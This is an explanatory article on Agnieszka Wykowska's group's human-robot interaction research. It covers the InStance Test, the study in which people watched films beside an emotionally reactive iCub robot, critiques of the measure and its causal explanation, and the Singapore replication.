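# Agnieszka Wykowska on Believed Shared Experience and the Intentional Stance Toward Robots

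## What is the intentional stance, and how is it measured toward a robot?

Taking the intentional stance means explaining and predicting something's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. In 2022 Serena Marchesi, Davide De Tommaso, Jairo Perez-Osorio and Agnieszka Wykowska reported that people became more willing to take this stance toward a humanoid robot after watching short films beside it while it showed emotional reactions. People who sat beside the same robot while it behaved like a machine did not change. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that the robot was sharing the experience.

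### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the idea in a 1971 article and developed it in a 1987 book, *The Intentional Stance*. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from the laws of nature. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, give the example of a ball that rolls toward the edge of a table and will fall once it crosses it. Someone taking the design stance reasons from what a thing was made to do, so a driver expects the car to slow when she presses the brake pedal, even if she knows nothing about the parts underneath. Someone taking the intentional stance reasons from beliefs and desires. If a friend holds out a glass of water, you naturally guess that he thinks you are thirsty and wants to help.

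In Dennett's account, an observer takes the intentional stance by treating a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. One of his examples is a chess-playing computer. An opponent who knew the program completely could calculate each reply from the design stance, but in practice it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and ask which move would help it do so.

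The procedure works whether or not the computer really wants anything, because the observer only has to treat it as if it did. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness* that, on Dennett's view, two people who ascribe the same mental states to a robot will make the same predictions, even if only one of them thinks the states are real. Whether people who talk this way about robots actually believe the robots have mental states is a separate question.

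People also switch between stances as it suits them. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, give the example of a smartphone. Its owner treats the beep of an incoming message as something the phone is designed to do, but may well ask the voice assistant why it is so stupid when it gives a wrong answer.

### Wykowska's group, InStance and iCub

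Wykowska, a psychologist who trained in Munich, leads the Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction unit at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa, according to her staff page, IIT's *Agnieszka Wykowska*. From 2017 to 2022 she ran the InStance project on a European Research Council grant of €1,499,937. According to the project description, IIT's *Intentional stance for social attunement*, the aim was to find out whether people take the intentional stance toward robots, under what conditions, and whether it affects how they engage with them socially. For example, people look where someone points because they assume that person wants to show them something, but they may see no reason to look where a machine's arm swings.

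The project examined four possible influences: subtle human-like behaviour in the robot, social signals such as eye contact, the observer's culture, and familiarity with robots. The final report, *Intentional stance for social attunement* on CORDIS, the European Commission's site for research results, lists more than 80 experiments, over 2,800 participants and 95 publications.

The group's robot is iCub, a child-sized humanoid that IIT developed for research. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* describes its 53 motor-driven degrees of freedom, which move its head, arms, hands, waist and legs. Lights behind the robot's face panel form a mouth and eyebrows to make facial expressions. Unlike a coffee machine, a robot like this leaves open which stance a person will take toward it.

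### How the InStance Test works

To study what leads people to adopt the intentional stance, the group needed a way to tell when someone had adopted it. Asking people directly works badly. Schellen and Wykowska mention an experiment in which participants met a remote-controlled chair and then had to say which of Dennett's stances they had adopted. To answer, participants needed some knowledge of his vocabulary and reliable insight into their own reasoning.

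The InStance Test (IST), which Marchesi and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the intentional stance indirectly. It consists of 34 picture scenarios, each a row of three photographs in which the robot iCub grasps, points, looks at something or moves its head. In 20 of them iCub is alone, in 13 it is with one or more people, and in one a human arm points at an object. The robot's expression stays the same throughout so that changes in it cannot affect the answers. Below the photographs, a mechanistic sentence explains the behaviour by the robot's workings, and a mentalistic sentence explains it by a mental state. Participants drag a slider from the midpoint toward the sentence that seems the more plausible description. The mechanistic sentence is on the left in half the items and on the right in the rest, and the items appear in random order.

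The stories have open endings, so either sentence could fit. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*, a news account of the film study, describes the item with the tools in the table below. Schellen and Wykowska describe the coins, and Datteri (2026) describes the cards and the ball in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*.

| What the photographs show | Mechanistic sentence | Mentalistic sentence |
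|---|---|---|
| iCub selects one of several tools on a table | It "grasped the closest object" | It "was fascinated by tool use" |
| iCub receives three coins and looks at them | It is counting | It thinks it deserves more |
| iCub leans toward an opponent's cards while he looks away | It lost its balance for a moment | It was trying to cheat |
| A girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her | It tracked her hand movements | It understood that she wanted the ball |

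The slider's position gives a score from 0 (fully mechanistic) to 100 (fully mentalistic). On the tool item, a participant who drags the slider most of the way toward "grasped the closest object" might score 20. Leaving it in the middle gives 50, which favours neither sentence, and a score of 80 means a strong but not total preference for "was fascinated by tool use".

A person's overall score is the average of all 34 items. An overall score of 20 or 80 reflects a fairly steady preference across scenes, but a 50 is ambiguous. It could come from someone who barely moved the slider, or from someone who chose the mechanistic extreme on 17 items and the mentalistic extreme on the other 17. Flipping one item from end to end moves the overall score by 100/34, or about 2.9 points, so a rise of six points could come from two such flips or from a slight drift on every item. *Tools and methods to study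 and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the stance may be a gradient and not a binary choice. Even so, the score measures a preference between mechanistic and mentalistic sentences, not how much mind a person thinks iCub has.

### The 2019 baseline

Marchesi and colleagues first gave the test online to 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72, of whom 84% were completely unfamiliar with robots. The mean score was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanistic side. The paper does not report a standard deviation for the overall scores, but its t-test implies one of about 14.6, which would put roughly two thirds of participants between 26 and 55. Age, gender and education made no detectable difference. Only 17 participants had some experience of robots. They averaged 36.69, against 41.50 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically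 significant.

Scores also varied widely from scene to scene. The most mechanistic item averaged 10.07 and the most mentalistic 78.16. To show that people sometimes take the intentional stance toward iCub, the authors tested the overall mean against zero and found it reliably higher. This is very weak evidence, since nobody can score below zero and a few mentalistic answers are enough to lift the mean above it. The item averages are better evidence, because nine of the 34 are above 50, which means that participants on average favored the mentalistic sentence in about a quarter of the scenes.

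Among the 89 participants who did not know robots, the answers also tended toward the ends of the slider, with relatively few in the middle. The authors suggest, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that people have one vocabulary for mindless things and another for thinking agents, and not much for anything in between. Most participants must still have chosen the mechanistic sentence for some scenes and the mentalistic one for others, because the average overall scores were moderate. The 62 people who scored below 50 averaged 34.19, and the 27 who scored above 50 averaged 58.27.

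Scores were similar in a later experiment, *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, with a mean of 43.62 and a standard deviation of 17.26. Participants took the test after watching iCub behave either mechanically or in a human-like way, and the averages for the two conditions were almost identical, at 43.80 and 43.44. So merely seeing human-like behaviour does not reliably raise the score.

### Does the test measure what it should?

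Before collecting any answers, Marchesi and colleagues had 14 philosophy graduates rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The raters saw no pictures and did not know that "Agent A" in the sentences was a robot. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, and the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, only slightly below the midpoint of 5. The team rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that stage, but the article gives no ratings for the new wording.

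Datteri doubts that the two kinds of sentence are clearly distinct, even now. In his view, saying that iCub "tracked" a girl's hand arguably credits the robot with an internal representation of the hand, which is already close to a mental state.

The statistical checks mostly tested consistency. Cronbach's alpha, a measure that approaches 1 when answers to different items rise and fall together, was 0.83, and no single item weakened it. This is good for a questionnaire of this kind, but it shows only that the items have something in common, which may not be the intentional stance. Scores did not correlate with two tests of the ability to read other people's mental states, but nearly everyone did almost perfectly on those tests, so the result is uninformative. The researchers also tried a version with a human in place of iCub. Participants found it very strange to read about a person in terms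 such as the calibration of motors, so there is no human benchmark to compare with the 40.73.

In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) gave the 34 items to 353 French speakers and ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways. They dropped two items because 23 participants had called them confusing, and repeated pruning left 12. The resulting test, the IST-2, gives two scores instead of the original's one. One covers six items that show iCub interacting with a person, and the other covers six that show it alone. The social scenes averaged 50.78 and the solitary ones 30.62. The gap was similar in a second sample of 135 people, with averages of 49.19 and 28.35.

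Averaging the item means in the 2019 table by Marchesi and colleagues gives about 50 for the 13 scenes with people and about 35 for the other 21. They had concluded that the presence of people in the photographs made no difference, but they had tested whether answers to those scenes were correlated, not whether they were higher. A score on this test therefore depends a good deal on which scenes it includes, and two sets of items are comparable only if they have a similar share of social scenes. It is still unclear whether the two IST-2 scores are separate dimensions or two sides of one tendency. They correlate at about 0.55, and in the second sample a single-factor model fitted nearly as well.

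### Anthropomorphism and other neighbours

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to things that are not human, as when people see faces in clouds. The intentional stance is a narrower concept. It is a strategy for explaining and predicting behaviour by referring only to mental states. A child who thinks a robot looks friendly has anthropomorphised it, but has not yet explained any of its behaviour.

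Spatola and colleagues also asked their participants to rate iCub on human-like qualities, and IST-2 scores correlated with perceived agency, sociability and liveliness at between 0.26 and 0.44. At the top of that range, the measures share about a fifth of their variance, which fits the researchers' view that they are related but distinct. The correlations were weaker in the second sample, which rated either NAO or Pepper. In their introduction, the researchers predict that people who enjoy effortful thinking will ascribe fewer mental states to a robot, since they should be readier to work out a mechanical explanation. These people ascribed slightly more, but the researchers present this in their discussion as the expected result.

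Psychologists also distinguish the intentional stance from theory of mind, the capacity to understand that others have mental states that may differ from one's own or be mistaken. An observer who explains someone's actions by that person's beliefs, but gets the beliefs wrong, has taken the intentional stance and failed at theory of mind. Each IST item therefore contrasts a mental explanation with a mechanical one, whereas a theory-of-mind test would contrast one belief with another.

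Datteri mainly objects that the test covers only half of Dennett's idea. Dennett's observer starts by assuming that the agent is rational, and uses that assumption to predict what the agent will do from its beliefs and desires. A participant can agree that iCub was trying to cheat without having any view on whether it will act sensibly on that wish. The objection seems right, so a high score shows that a participant prefers mentalistic descriptions, but shows little about what they expect the robot to do next.

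Schellen and Wykowska named two further drawbacks in 2019. The photographs show only one type of robot, and people differ widely in how they perceive different robots. Participants also judge pictured scenes, so they can answer without ever having met a robot. The film study dealt with the second problem by seating people next to iCub and giving them the test before and after.

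## What happened when people watched films with iCub?

Just watching iCub behave in a human-like way had not raised people's scores on the InStance Test. In the film study, participants also interacted with the robot. iCub greeted each person, looked them in the eye and then reacted to a few short films that the two of them watched side by side.

Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues described the work in a 2021 preprint, *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience increases the likelihood of adopting…*, and published it in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in July 2022. They use "phenomenological experience" to mean what it is like to undergo something, such as watching a film. They ran three experiments with a total of 119 participants at IIT in Genoa. iCub's behavior was human-like in Experiments 1 and 2 and machine-like in Experiment 3.

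### The session

The 2024 methods paper, for which Marchesi and colleagues rebuilt Experiments 2 and 3 in Singapore, describes the procedure most fully. Each participant completed half of the IST before any contact with the robot. After learning that the task was to watch three documentary videos with iCub, the participant sat down beside it, about 1.30 metres away. The participant completed the other half of the test after the films.

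The films were very short. The 2024 paper gives their length as "1.21 min" each and "4.3 min" in total. These figures only agree if the digits after the point are seconds, since three clips of 1 minute 21 seconds last 4 minutes 3 seconds. Live Science gives two minutes per clip, which would make the total six minutes.

Marchesi and Wykowska told Live Science that they chose watching videos because friends and family often do it together. They used clips of animals, with no human or robot characters, to avoid biasing the answers. A film about a lovable robot might have changed how people described iCub, regardless of what iCub did beside them.

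### The two versions of iCub

In the human-like condition, an experimenter secretly ran the conversation, a method called Wizard of Oz control. At the start, iCub said hello, introduced itself, asked the participant's name and invited them to watch some videos together. At the end, it said goodbye and asked them to go on to the questionnaires. An actor had recorded the lines, and the team had edited the voice to suit iCub's childlike appearance. The experimenter played each line through two speakers on the floor behind the robot, so that the sound seemed to come from iCub. Cameras in iCub's eyes detected the participant's face so the robot could make eye contact.

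The team programmed iCub's reactions to occur at the climax of each film, so the reactions needed no live operator. They had designed and validated three displays, for sadness, awe and happiness, which combined facial expressions and sounds with movements of the head, torso and arms. To make the movements look natural, they borrowed principles from animation and had the joints speed up and slow down smoothly. iCub could laugh at a funny scene without understanding anything on the screen, because the researchers knew when the scene was coming.

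This makes the experiment a study of how people respond to a robot that seems sociable, regardless of what iCub could do by itself. Marchesi and colleagues present the arrangement as a way to get a natural interaction without artificial intelligence that can produce one. It also gave them more control than a human actor would have, since an actor would struggle to laugh exactly the same way for dozens of participants.

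For the machine-like condition, the team replaced iCub's social behaviors with mechanical ones. They switched off its cameras, so it could not make eye contact. It ran a preprogrammed calibration of its joints instead of greeting anyone, while a synthetic voice described the steps. A plain beep replaced every emotional sound. Marchesi and Wykowska compared it to the sound of a car's parking sensor as the car nears an obstacle.

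| | Human-like condition | Machine-like condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the films | Greets the participant, asks their name, invites them to watch | Calibrates its joints and describes the process |
| Eye contact | Yes, using the cameras in its eyes | None, cameras off |
| Voice | Recordings of an actor | Text-to-speech |
| Sounds during the films | Emotional reactions, such as laughter | Beeps |
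| Movements during the films | Displays of sadness, awe and happiness | Repetitive movements of torso, head and neck |

The machine-like robot still talked, moved and made noises during the films, and participants sat beside it for the same clips. If sitting near an impressive machine were enough to raise scores, scores should have risen in this condition too. The comparison cannot show which of the differences in the table mattered, because the researchers changed them all at once.

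### Why the human-like experiment was run twice

Splitting the IST in two kept participants from judging the same pictures twice, so they could not repeat their earlier answers. But people describe some scenes in mentalistic terms much more readily than others. If the second half contained more of those scenes, scores would rise even if nobody had changed their mind about iCub.

In Experiments 1 and 2, people watched the same films in the same room with iCub, which behaved in the same human-like way. The experiments differed only in which items came before the films and which came after. In the preprint, Marchesi and colleagues report a single result for the human-like robot, that people were more inclined to take the intentional stance after the interaction. In the 2024 paper, the team gives average scores only for Experiments 2 and 3, which it repeated in Singapore.

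Those averages also provide a check on the split. Participants in Experiment 2 averaged 41.72 on the first half. For their whole-test average to match either earlier sample (40.73 or 43.62), they would have had to average about 40 or 46 on the second half. They actually averaged 54.08, so an easier set of pictures is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

### The scores

Judging by the statistics in the 2024 paper, Experiments 2 and 3 had 80 Italian participants in total, apparently 40 in each, which leaves 39 for Experiment 1. The standard deviations in brackets show how widely individual scores spread around each average.

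| Condition | Before the films | After the films | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like (Experiment 2) | 41.72 (14.28) | 54.08 (16.65) | +12.36 |
| Machine-like (Experiment 3) | 43.41 (14.62) | 44.97 (16.31) | +1.56 |

The human-like group gained 12.36 points and the machine-like group gained 1.56, a difference of 10.80. These were separate experiments with separate participants, so the groups could have differed from the start, but their starting scores were only 1.69 points apart. The human-like group started lower, so comparing only the scores after the films would slightly understate the effect, at 9.11 points.

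Marchesi and colleagues analysed the Italian and Singaporean results together and found that scores rose reliably with the human-like robot but not with the machine-like one. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the Italian result would also be reliable alone. The calculation has to assume how closely people's second scores followed their first. A pessimistic assumption, for two halves of one questionnaire, is that they were completely unrelated. Even then, if both versions of the robot had the same effect, a gap of 10.80 points or more in either direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. With a more realistic correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 18 points. So the difference was probably real, but 80 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

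### How big was the change?

Researchers often judge the size of a gain by dividing it by the standard deviation of the starting scores. For the human-like group, that gives 12.36/14.28, or about 0.87, which psychologists would usually call large. If the starting scores followed a bell curve, a person who began at the average and gained 12.36 points would have ended up above roughly 81% of them. The machine-like group's gain was about 0.11 standard deviations. Subtracting that from the human-like group's gain leaves about 0.75, which is a better estimate of what the human-like behaviour added.

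Assuming that each half of the test had 17 items, moving the slider from one end to the other on a single item would add 5.9 points to the score, twice as much as on the full test. The average gain was therefore equal to about two complete reversals out of 17, or a shift of 12 points on every item.

The average could also have risen because a few people changed a great deal. If a third of the participants had gone up by 37 points and the rest had not changed, the average would have risen by the same 12 points, but the standard deviation would have grown from 14 to about 23, unless the people who changed were mostly those who had started low. The standard deviation grew to only 16.65, and it grew by nearly as much in the machine-like group, where the average hardly changed. This suggests that many participants shifted moderately, though only the individual scores could show whether they did.

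The human-like group started about eight points on the mechanistic side of the midpoint and finished about four points on the mentalistic side. If we again assume that scores followed a bell curve, the share of people who leaned mentalistic would have risen from a little over a quarter to about 60%. The other 40% or so would still have preferred the mechanistic sentences overall, even after iCub had asked their name and laughed at the film with them.

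Marchesi and Wykowska told Live Science that they had expected an effect but were "very surprised" by how well the procedure worked. Live Science went further and reported that the robot tricked people into thinking it was self-aware. An average of 54 on a scale from 0 to 100 does not support that, and none of the IST sentences quoted in the story mentions self-awareness. The story also described the other group as "firmly" keeping to a mechanistic stance, but that group finished at 44.97, only five points below the midpoint.

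In the 2019 baseline study by Marchesi and colleagues, the 27 robot novices who leaned mentalistic had seen only photographs of iCub, yet they averaged about four points higher than the people who had just watched films with it.

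## Was it the belief in a shared experience that changed people's answers?

In the title of their paper, Marchesi and colleagues attribute the 12-point rise with the human-like iCub to people's belief that they and the robot were sharing an experience. They are more cautious in the abstract, where they write that a short encounter works by "presumably inducing a 'like-me' impression and social bonding".

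### From a shared laugh to a mind

According to this explanation, when iCub laughs at a funny scene, the person next to it assumes that iCub finds the scene funny too. iCub then seems "like me" to that person, and a small social bond forms. When the person later sees a photograph of iCub looking at three coins, it feels natural to explain the look by what iCub thinks, as they would with a friend.

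Research on people makes parts of this plausible. The developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" proposal is that infants begin to understand other people by noticing that others act as they do, and so probably feel as they do. Watching something together also seems to create closeness. Wouter Wolf and Michael Tomasello reported in 2020 that two-year-olds approached an unfamiliar adult more quickly if the adult had watched a film with them than if the adult had read a book beside them. *Android Pretending to Have Similar Traits of Imagination as Humans Evokes Stronger…* reports a parallel finding from an experiment with an android. People credited it with more capacity to feel when it pretended to have a human-like imagination.

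It is doubtful that participants believed the robot was sharing their experience. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, review earlier work on which mental states people ascribe to robots. In a 2007 study, people credited robots with memory and planning but not with fear or pleasure. In a 2010 study, they accepted that a robot could see red or smell a banana, but not that it could feel pain or anger. Enjoying a film belongs with the states that people denied robots in these studies. So for the explanation to hold, a session of a few minutes must have led people to make the kind of ascription they resist most, and this must then have made them readier to accept milder ones, such as that iCub understood what a girl wanted.

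People may have come to believe that iCub was sharing the experience, since hearing the robot laugh beside them may be more persuasive than reading a question on a form. But we can't tell from the IST scores whether they did, because the group wrote the test before it ran the film study, and none of its items is about whether iCub enjoyed the films. "Presumably" is the right word, because the group inferred the belief from the pattern of scores.

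### What else could have raised the scores?

The human-like iCub also talked to people, looked them in the eye and spoke with an actor's voice. Any of these might raise scores even if people held no belief about the films.

Eye contact alone can change how people treat a robot. In a study by Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska (2021), participants could either help a humanoid robot by giving it correct information or mislead it for a possible reward. People who had just deceived the robot became more honest after it made eye contact with them.

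The greeting may have worked by making iCub seem capable. Pérez-Osorio, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) found that what people expect of a particular robot influences how readily they explain its behaviour in terms of mental states. A robot that asks your name and invites you to watch a film seems able to hold a conversation, which makes it easier to suppose that it thinks it deserves more coins.

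The actor's voice is also a problem, because participants heard real human expression coming from the robot's direction. And even if iCub's reactions to the films changed people's answers, they may have done so by suggesting that it understood the films. Someone could conclude that iCub can tell a funny scene from a sad one without supposing that it enjoys either.

According to Marchesi and colleagues, the machine-like iCub's routine included preparing its cameras to receive the films from the screen. Both versions of the robot therefore appeared to take in the films in some sense, but only one of them raised scores. This supports the authors' case, because thinking that a robot is registering the same pictures is apparently not enough to raise scores.

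The two versions ran as separate experiments, so the groups may also have differed in how quickly they warm to a sociable robot. Their similar starting scores do not rule this out, because such a difference would only appear after they met the robot.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, since they answered questions about iCub's mind, met a charming iCub, and then answered more questions about its mind. The machine-like condition does not control for this, because participants who met a beeping robot may have guessed that the researchers wanted a different answer. But if both groups had been trying to please the researchers, the machine-like group's scores should probably have fallen, and they rose slightly.

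### Is the explanation circular?

Believing that iCub enjoys a film already means ascribing a mental state to it, so it would be circular to say that this belief led people to ascribe a mind to iCub.

A decent reply is that the test pictures show tools, cards and coins, so the explanation has to be that attributing one mental state to iCub leads people to attribute others. Someone who thinks iCub enjoys a film becomes more willing to say that it was trying to cheat at cards. This is an empirical claim about psychology, and it could be false, because people might treat iCub as a good film companion and still describe its card playing in terms of balance and motors.

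The reply leaves open whether people first see a mind in the robot or first believe they are sharing an experience with it. In *I See What You Mean* (2012), Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues studied how ascribing intentions to others affects attention, and concluded that people share goals and attention only with those they believe to have intentions. On that view, people see a mind before they share, whereas the film study's explanation is that sharing leads them to see a mind.

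Both could be true, with each step strengthening the other. But if people must already see iCub as having some sort of mind before its laugh can count as shared, something else has to start the process. The greeting and the eye contact are the obvious candidates, since both came before the first film.

### Studies that separate the ingredients

The most useful comparison comes from Abubshait, Pérez-Osorio and colleagues (2021), who had people classify colours with iCub. Both groups did the same task, but the researchers told one group that they were collaborating with the robot and the other that they were doing the task for themselves. Participants took the IST before and after, and those told they were collaborating were more likely to adopt the intentional stance afterwards.

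Since the task was the same, the difference must come from how people understood it. This supports the idea that doing something together matters. It also suggests that the shared experience is less important, because classifying colours offers very little to enjoy or be moved by. A sense of being on the same side may be enough to change people's answers.

Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub increases the likelihood of adopting…*. Their participants worked with iCub to track and detect targets, each with a different role in reaching a common goal, and were more likely to see iCub as intentional afterwards than before. This is weaker evidence than the colour experiment because the increase could have come from spending time with the robot rather than from sharing the task.

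If believing in a shared experience matters, human-like behaviour without that belief should change people's answers less. The pupil-dilation study *I Am Looking for Your Mind* comes close to testing this. Its participants watched iCub pretend to play solitaire on a laptop and occasionally turn its head toward a second monitor showing videos. In the human-like version, iCub reproduced varied eye and head movements recorded from a person. In the machine-like version, it repeated a single pattern. All 34 people in the analysis saw both versions and answered half of the IST after each. Their average scores after the two versions were almost identical.

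A second analysis in the same paper did find an effect. The researchers set aside the 13 people with middling scores and counted only which side of the midpoint each answer fell on. The remaining 21 people chose the mentalistic sentence more often after the human-like behaviour. The two results can both be correct, because the second analysis ignores how far people moved the slider. However, it also leaves out more than a third of the sample. The researchers warn that seeing both versions may have hidden a difference, since an impression from the first could carry over to the second. The most likely reading is that lifelike movement has a small effect when the robot doesn't interact with the person watching.

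The result that is hardest to square with this explanation comes from a school lecture. In *The role of prior exposure in the likelihood of adopting the Intentional…* (2023), Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues gave Italian students aged 18 and 19 a 45-minute presentation on how robots work, then showed them two videos of the film experiment. One showed the scene as a participant would see it, and the other showed the experimenter controlling iCub from another room. The researchers wanted to make clear that the robot had no will of its own, and they expected scores to fall.

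They rose instead, by about seven points on average.

| Students | Number | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art school | 56 | 34.47 | 41.67 | +7.20 |
| Schools with a technical component | 37 | 39.77 | 53.86 | +14.09 |
| Purely scientific school | 41 | about 30.6 | about 30.9 | about +0.3 |

Roselli and colleagues do not report the last row separately, but it follows from the averages they give for the combined scientific and technical group. The technical students gained slightly more than the people who had actually watched films with iCub, while the scientific students did not change. The groups are small, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

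The researchers offer two explanations. People tend to like things more as they become familiar with them, so the students may have warmed to robots in general. Or, after seeing the hidden operator, they may have imagined a person controlling iCub in the test pictures too, and described that person's intentions. The team reasoned that this second effect should be stronger in scenes that include a human. Scores rose whether or not a human was present, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, although a student could imagine a hidden operator without seeing anyone in the picture.

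Neither explanation involves sharing an experience with iCub, and the students had just seen that the robot's part in the film session was a performance. So people's answers can become more mentalistic without the belief in a shared experience that Marchesi and colleagues propose as the cause. The result also makes it harder to attribute every such rise to participants giving the answers they think the researchers want, since the lecture favored mechanistic answers.

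The rise after the lecture is limited evidence because no group skipped the lecture, and a different mix of scenes in the second half of the IST could also explain it. The film study is stronger in this respect because it had the machine-like condition for comparison. But collaboration and familiarity are now possible explanations too, and the film study does not separate their effects from that of shared experience.

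### Choosing a description and believing in a mind

Even if the films did make people think of iCub as a companion, it would still be unclear whether anyone came to believe that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke complain that researchers often treat four separate questions as one.

| Question | What the film study can answer |
|---|---|
| Do robots have minds? | Nothing, since it measured people's responses |
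| Do people think that robots have minds? | Nothing directly, since the IST does not ask |
| What mental states do people ascribe to robots? | People preferred mentalistic descriptions more often after the human-like session |
| Does ascribing mental states help people predict what robots do? | Nothing, since participants made no predictions |

Thellman and Ziemke use Donald Duck to illustrate the difference between ascribing a mental state and believing it is there. When he chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale for stealing his popcorn, viewers explain the chase by his anger, though they know that a drawing is not angry. A participant could likewise choose "was fascinated by tool use" without believing that the robot was fascinated. They also cite research in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms but, when asked directly, denied that it had a mind.

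Edoardo Datteri, the philosopher who criticised the IST, disagrees with part of this. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on his definition, attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it. A viewer who calls Donald Duck angry while believing that he has no anger is therefore only talking as if he were angry. This dispute is about the word "attribute" and makes little difference to the film study. If Datteri is right, moving a slider toward a mentalistic sentence does not by itself show an attribution, because people can say things they do not believe.

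Thellman, Datteri and colleagues asked about belief directly in a pilot survey of 66 Swedish speakers. Only three said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, while 47 said they don't and 16 did not know. People were more open to the possibility in principle. Twelve said robots can have thoughts and intentions, 34 said they cannot and 20 were unsure. Participants then considered a series of statements about thinking and consciousness and answered again, and 60 of the 66 did not change their answer.

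The survey respondents had not just watched a film with iCub, and they were answering about robots in general, so we can't tell from their answers what the Italian participants believed. But fewer than one in 20 respondents said that robots have thoughts, while well over half of the human-like group probably ended up leaning toward mentalistic descriptions. That gap is large enough to suggest that many people can prefer such descriptions without believing them.

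Live Science was less careful, telling readers that the intentional stance meant participants "believed that the robot had its own thoughts and desires", although the IST has no question about this. BBC Science Focus' *Robots need to act more human-like to help us bond with them* stayed closer to the test by reporting how people rated the robot's actions. The magazine also quoted Wykowska, who spoke of a higher likelihood of attributing "intentional agency" to the robot.

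### An experiment that would isolate the belief

To test the explanation, researchers would need to keep iCub's behaviour the same for everyone and change only what people think it is experiencing. *Social inclusion of robots depends on the way a robot is presented…* (2022) similarly changed the robot's introduction and not the robot itself. Participants played a ball-tossing game before and after a video that presented iCub either as an artificial system or as an intentional agent.

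A test would need to separate having an experience from sharing it. Telling half the participants that iCub feels nothing would not be enough, because it would also discourage them from seeing any mind in it, and the circularity would return. The test needs three randomly assigned groups. Everyone meets the same iCub, which greets them, makes eye contact and laughs at the same moments.

| What the experimenter tells participants | Does iCub seem to react to a film? | Is it the participant's film? |
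|---|---|---|
| iCub is watching your screen and reacting to it | Yes | Yes |
| iCub is watching a different film on its own screen and reacting to that | Yes | No |
| iCub's reactions are recordings that play at set times | No | No |

For the second story to be convincing, the researchers would have to pair clips whose funny or sad moments come at the same second, so that iCub's laugh fits either film. They would also swap the two halves of the IST between participants within each group. They would wait until after the second half to ask people whether they thought iCub was watching the same film, felt anything, and has a mind, because asking earlier could influence the scores.

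Thellman and Ziemke's preferred measure, a false-belief task, would be a good addition. iCub would see someone put a toy in a box, and someone else would move the toy while iCub was looking away. Participants would then predict where iCub would search. Someone who expects it to look in the original box is using a belief they have ascribed to iCub, not just choosing a sentence about the robot.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the original. If the belief accounts for half of the 10.8-point gap between the human-like and machine-like conditions, and people's two scores correlate at 0.5, each group would need about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The film study had 119 participants across its three experiments.

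If scores rose most in the group that thought iCub was watching the same film as them, Marchesi and colleagues would have good evidence that believing in a shared experience changed people's answers. If scores rose equally in both groups that thought iCub was reacting to a film, and less in the group that knew about the recordings, that would suggest that iCub's apparent feelings matter but sharing them does not. If scores rose equally in all three groups, the most likely cause would be iCub's sociable behaviour, regardless of what people believed about the films.

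## Does the effect hold elsewhere, and does it change how people act?

The effect seems to hold in Singapore too, though scores rose only about half as much there as in Italy. Wykowska's group has also looked for effects beyond the questionnaire, in how people time their actions with iCub and where they look when it turns its head.

### The Singapore replication

For their 2024 methods paper, Marchesi and colleagues repeated Experiments 2 and 3 at Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, which has its own iCub. They recreated the Italian setup and kept the robot's gestures and expressions the same. Standard deviations are in brackets.

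| Condition in Singapore | Participants | Before the films | After the films | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 52 | 42.77 (14.52) | 48.62 (21.36) | +5.85 |
| Machine-like | 40 | 43.89 (13.89) | 43.01 (18.65) | −0.88 |

When the team pooled the data from both countries, scores changed clearly differently depending on which version of iCub people met (interaction between time and robot behaviour, F(1,168) = 12.5, p < .001, partial eta squared = .07). The version accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much scores changed, after setting aside differences linked to nationality.

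Marchesi and colleagues call this a replication because the same pattern appeared in another laboratory and culture, and because no test involving nationality was significant. That is a reasonable description of the pattern, but the pooled test doesn't show that the Singapore data would have been convincing alone. The Italian participants, whose human-like group gained 12.36 points, contributed a good deal to the result.

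In Singapore, the human-like group's change exceeded the machine-like group's by 6.73 points. In Italy, the gap was 10.80 points. Judging from the published averages and F values, people's two scores correlated at about 0.55. With that correlation, the 95% confidence interval for the Singapore gap runs from just below zero to about 14 points, so the gap is borderline statistically significant.

The two countries may also have responded differently, even though the effect of nationality was not significant. The same calculation suggests that the effect of human-like behaviour could be anything from 6 points smaller in Italy than in Singapore to 14 points larger. The paper gives the p-values for nationality only as "all *p*s >.07". At least one was probably close to .07, because a test of whether scores rose more in Italy across both versions of the robot gives about that value. The Singaporean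 average also stayed below 50 after the human-like session, so the typical participant there still leaned slightly toward mechanistic descriptions.

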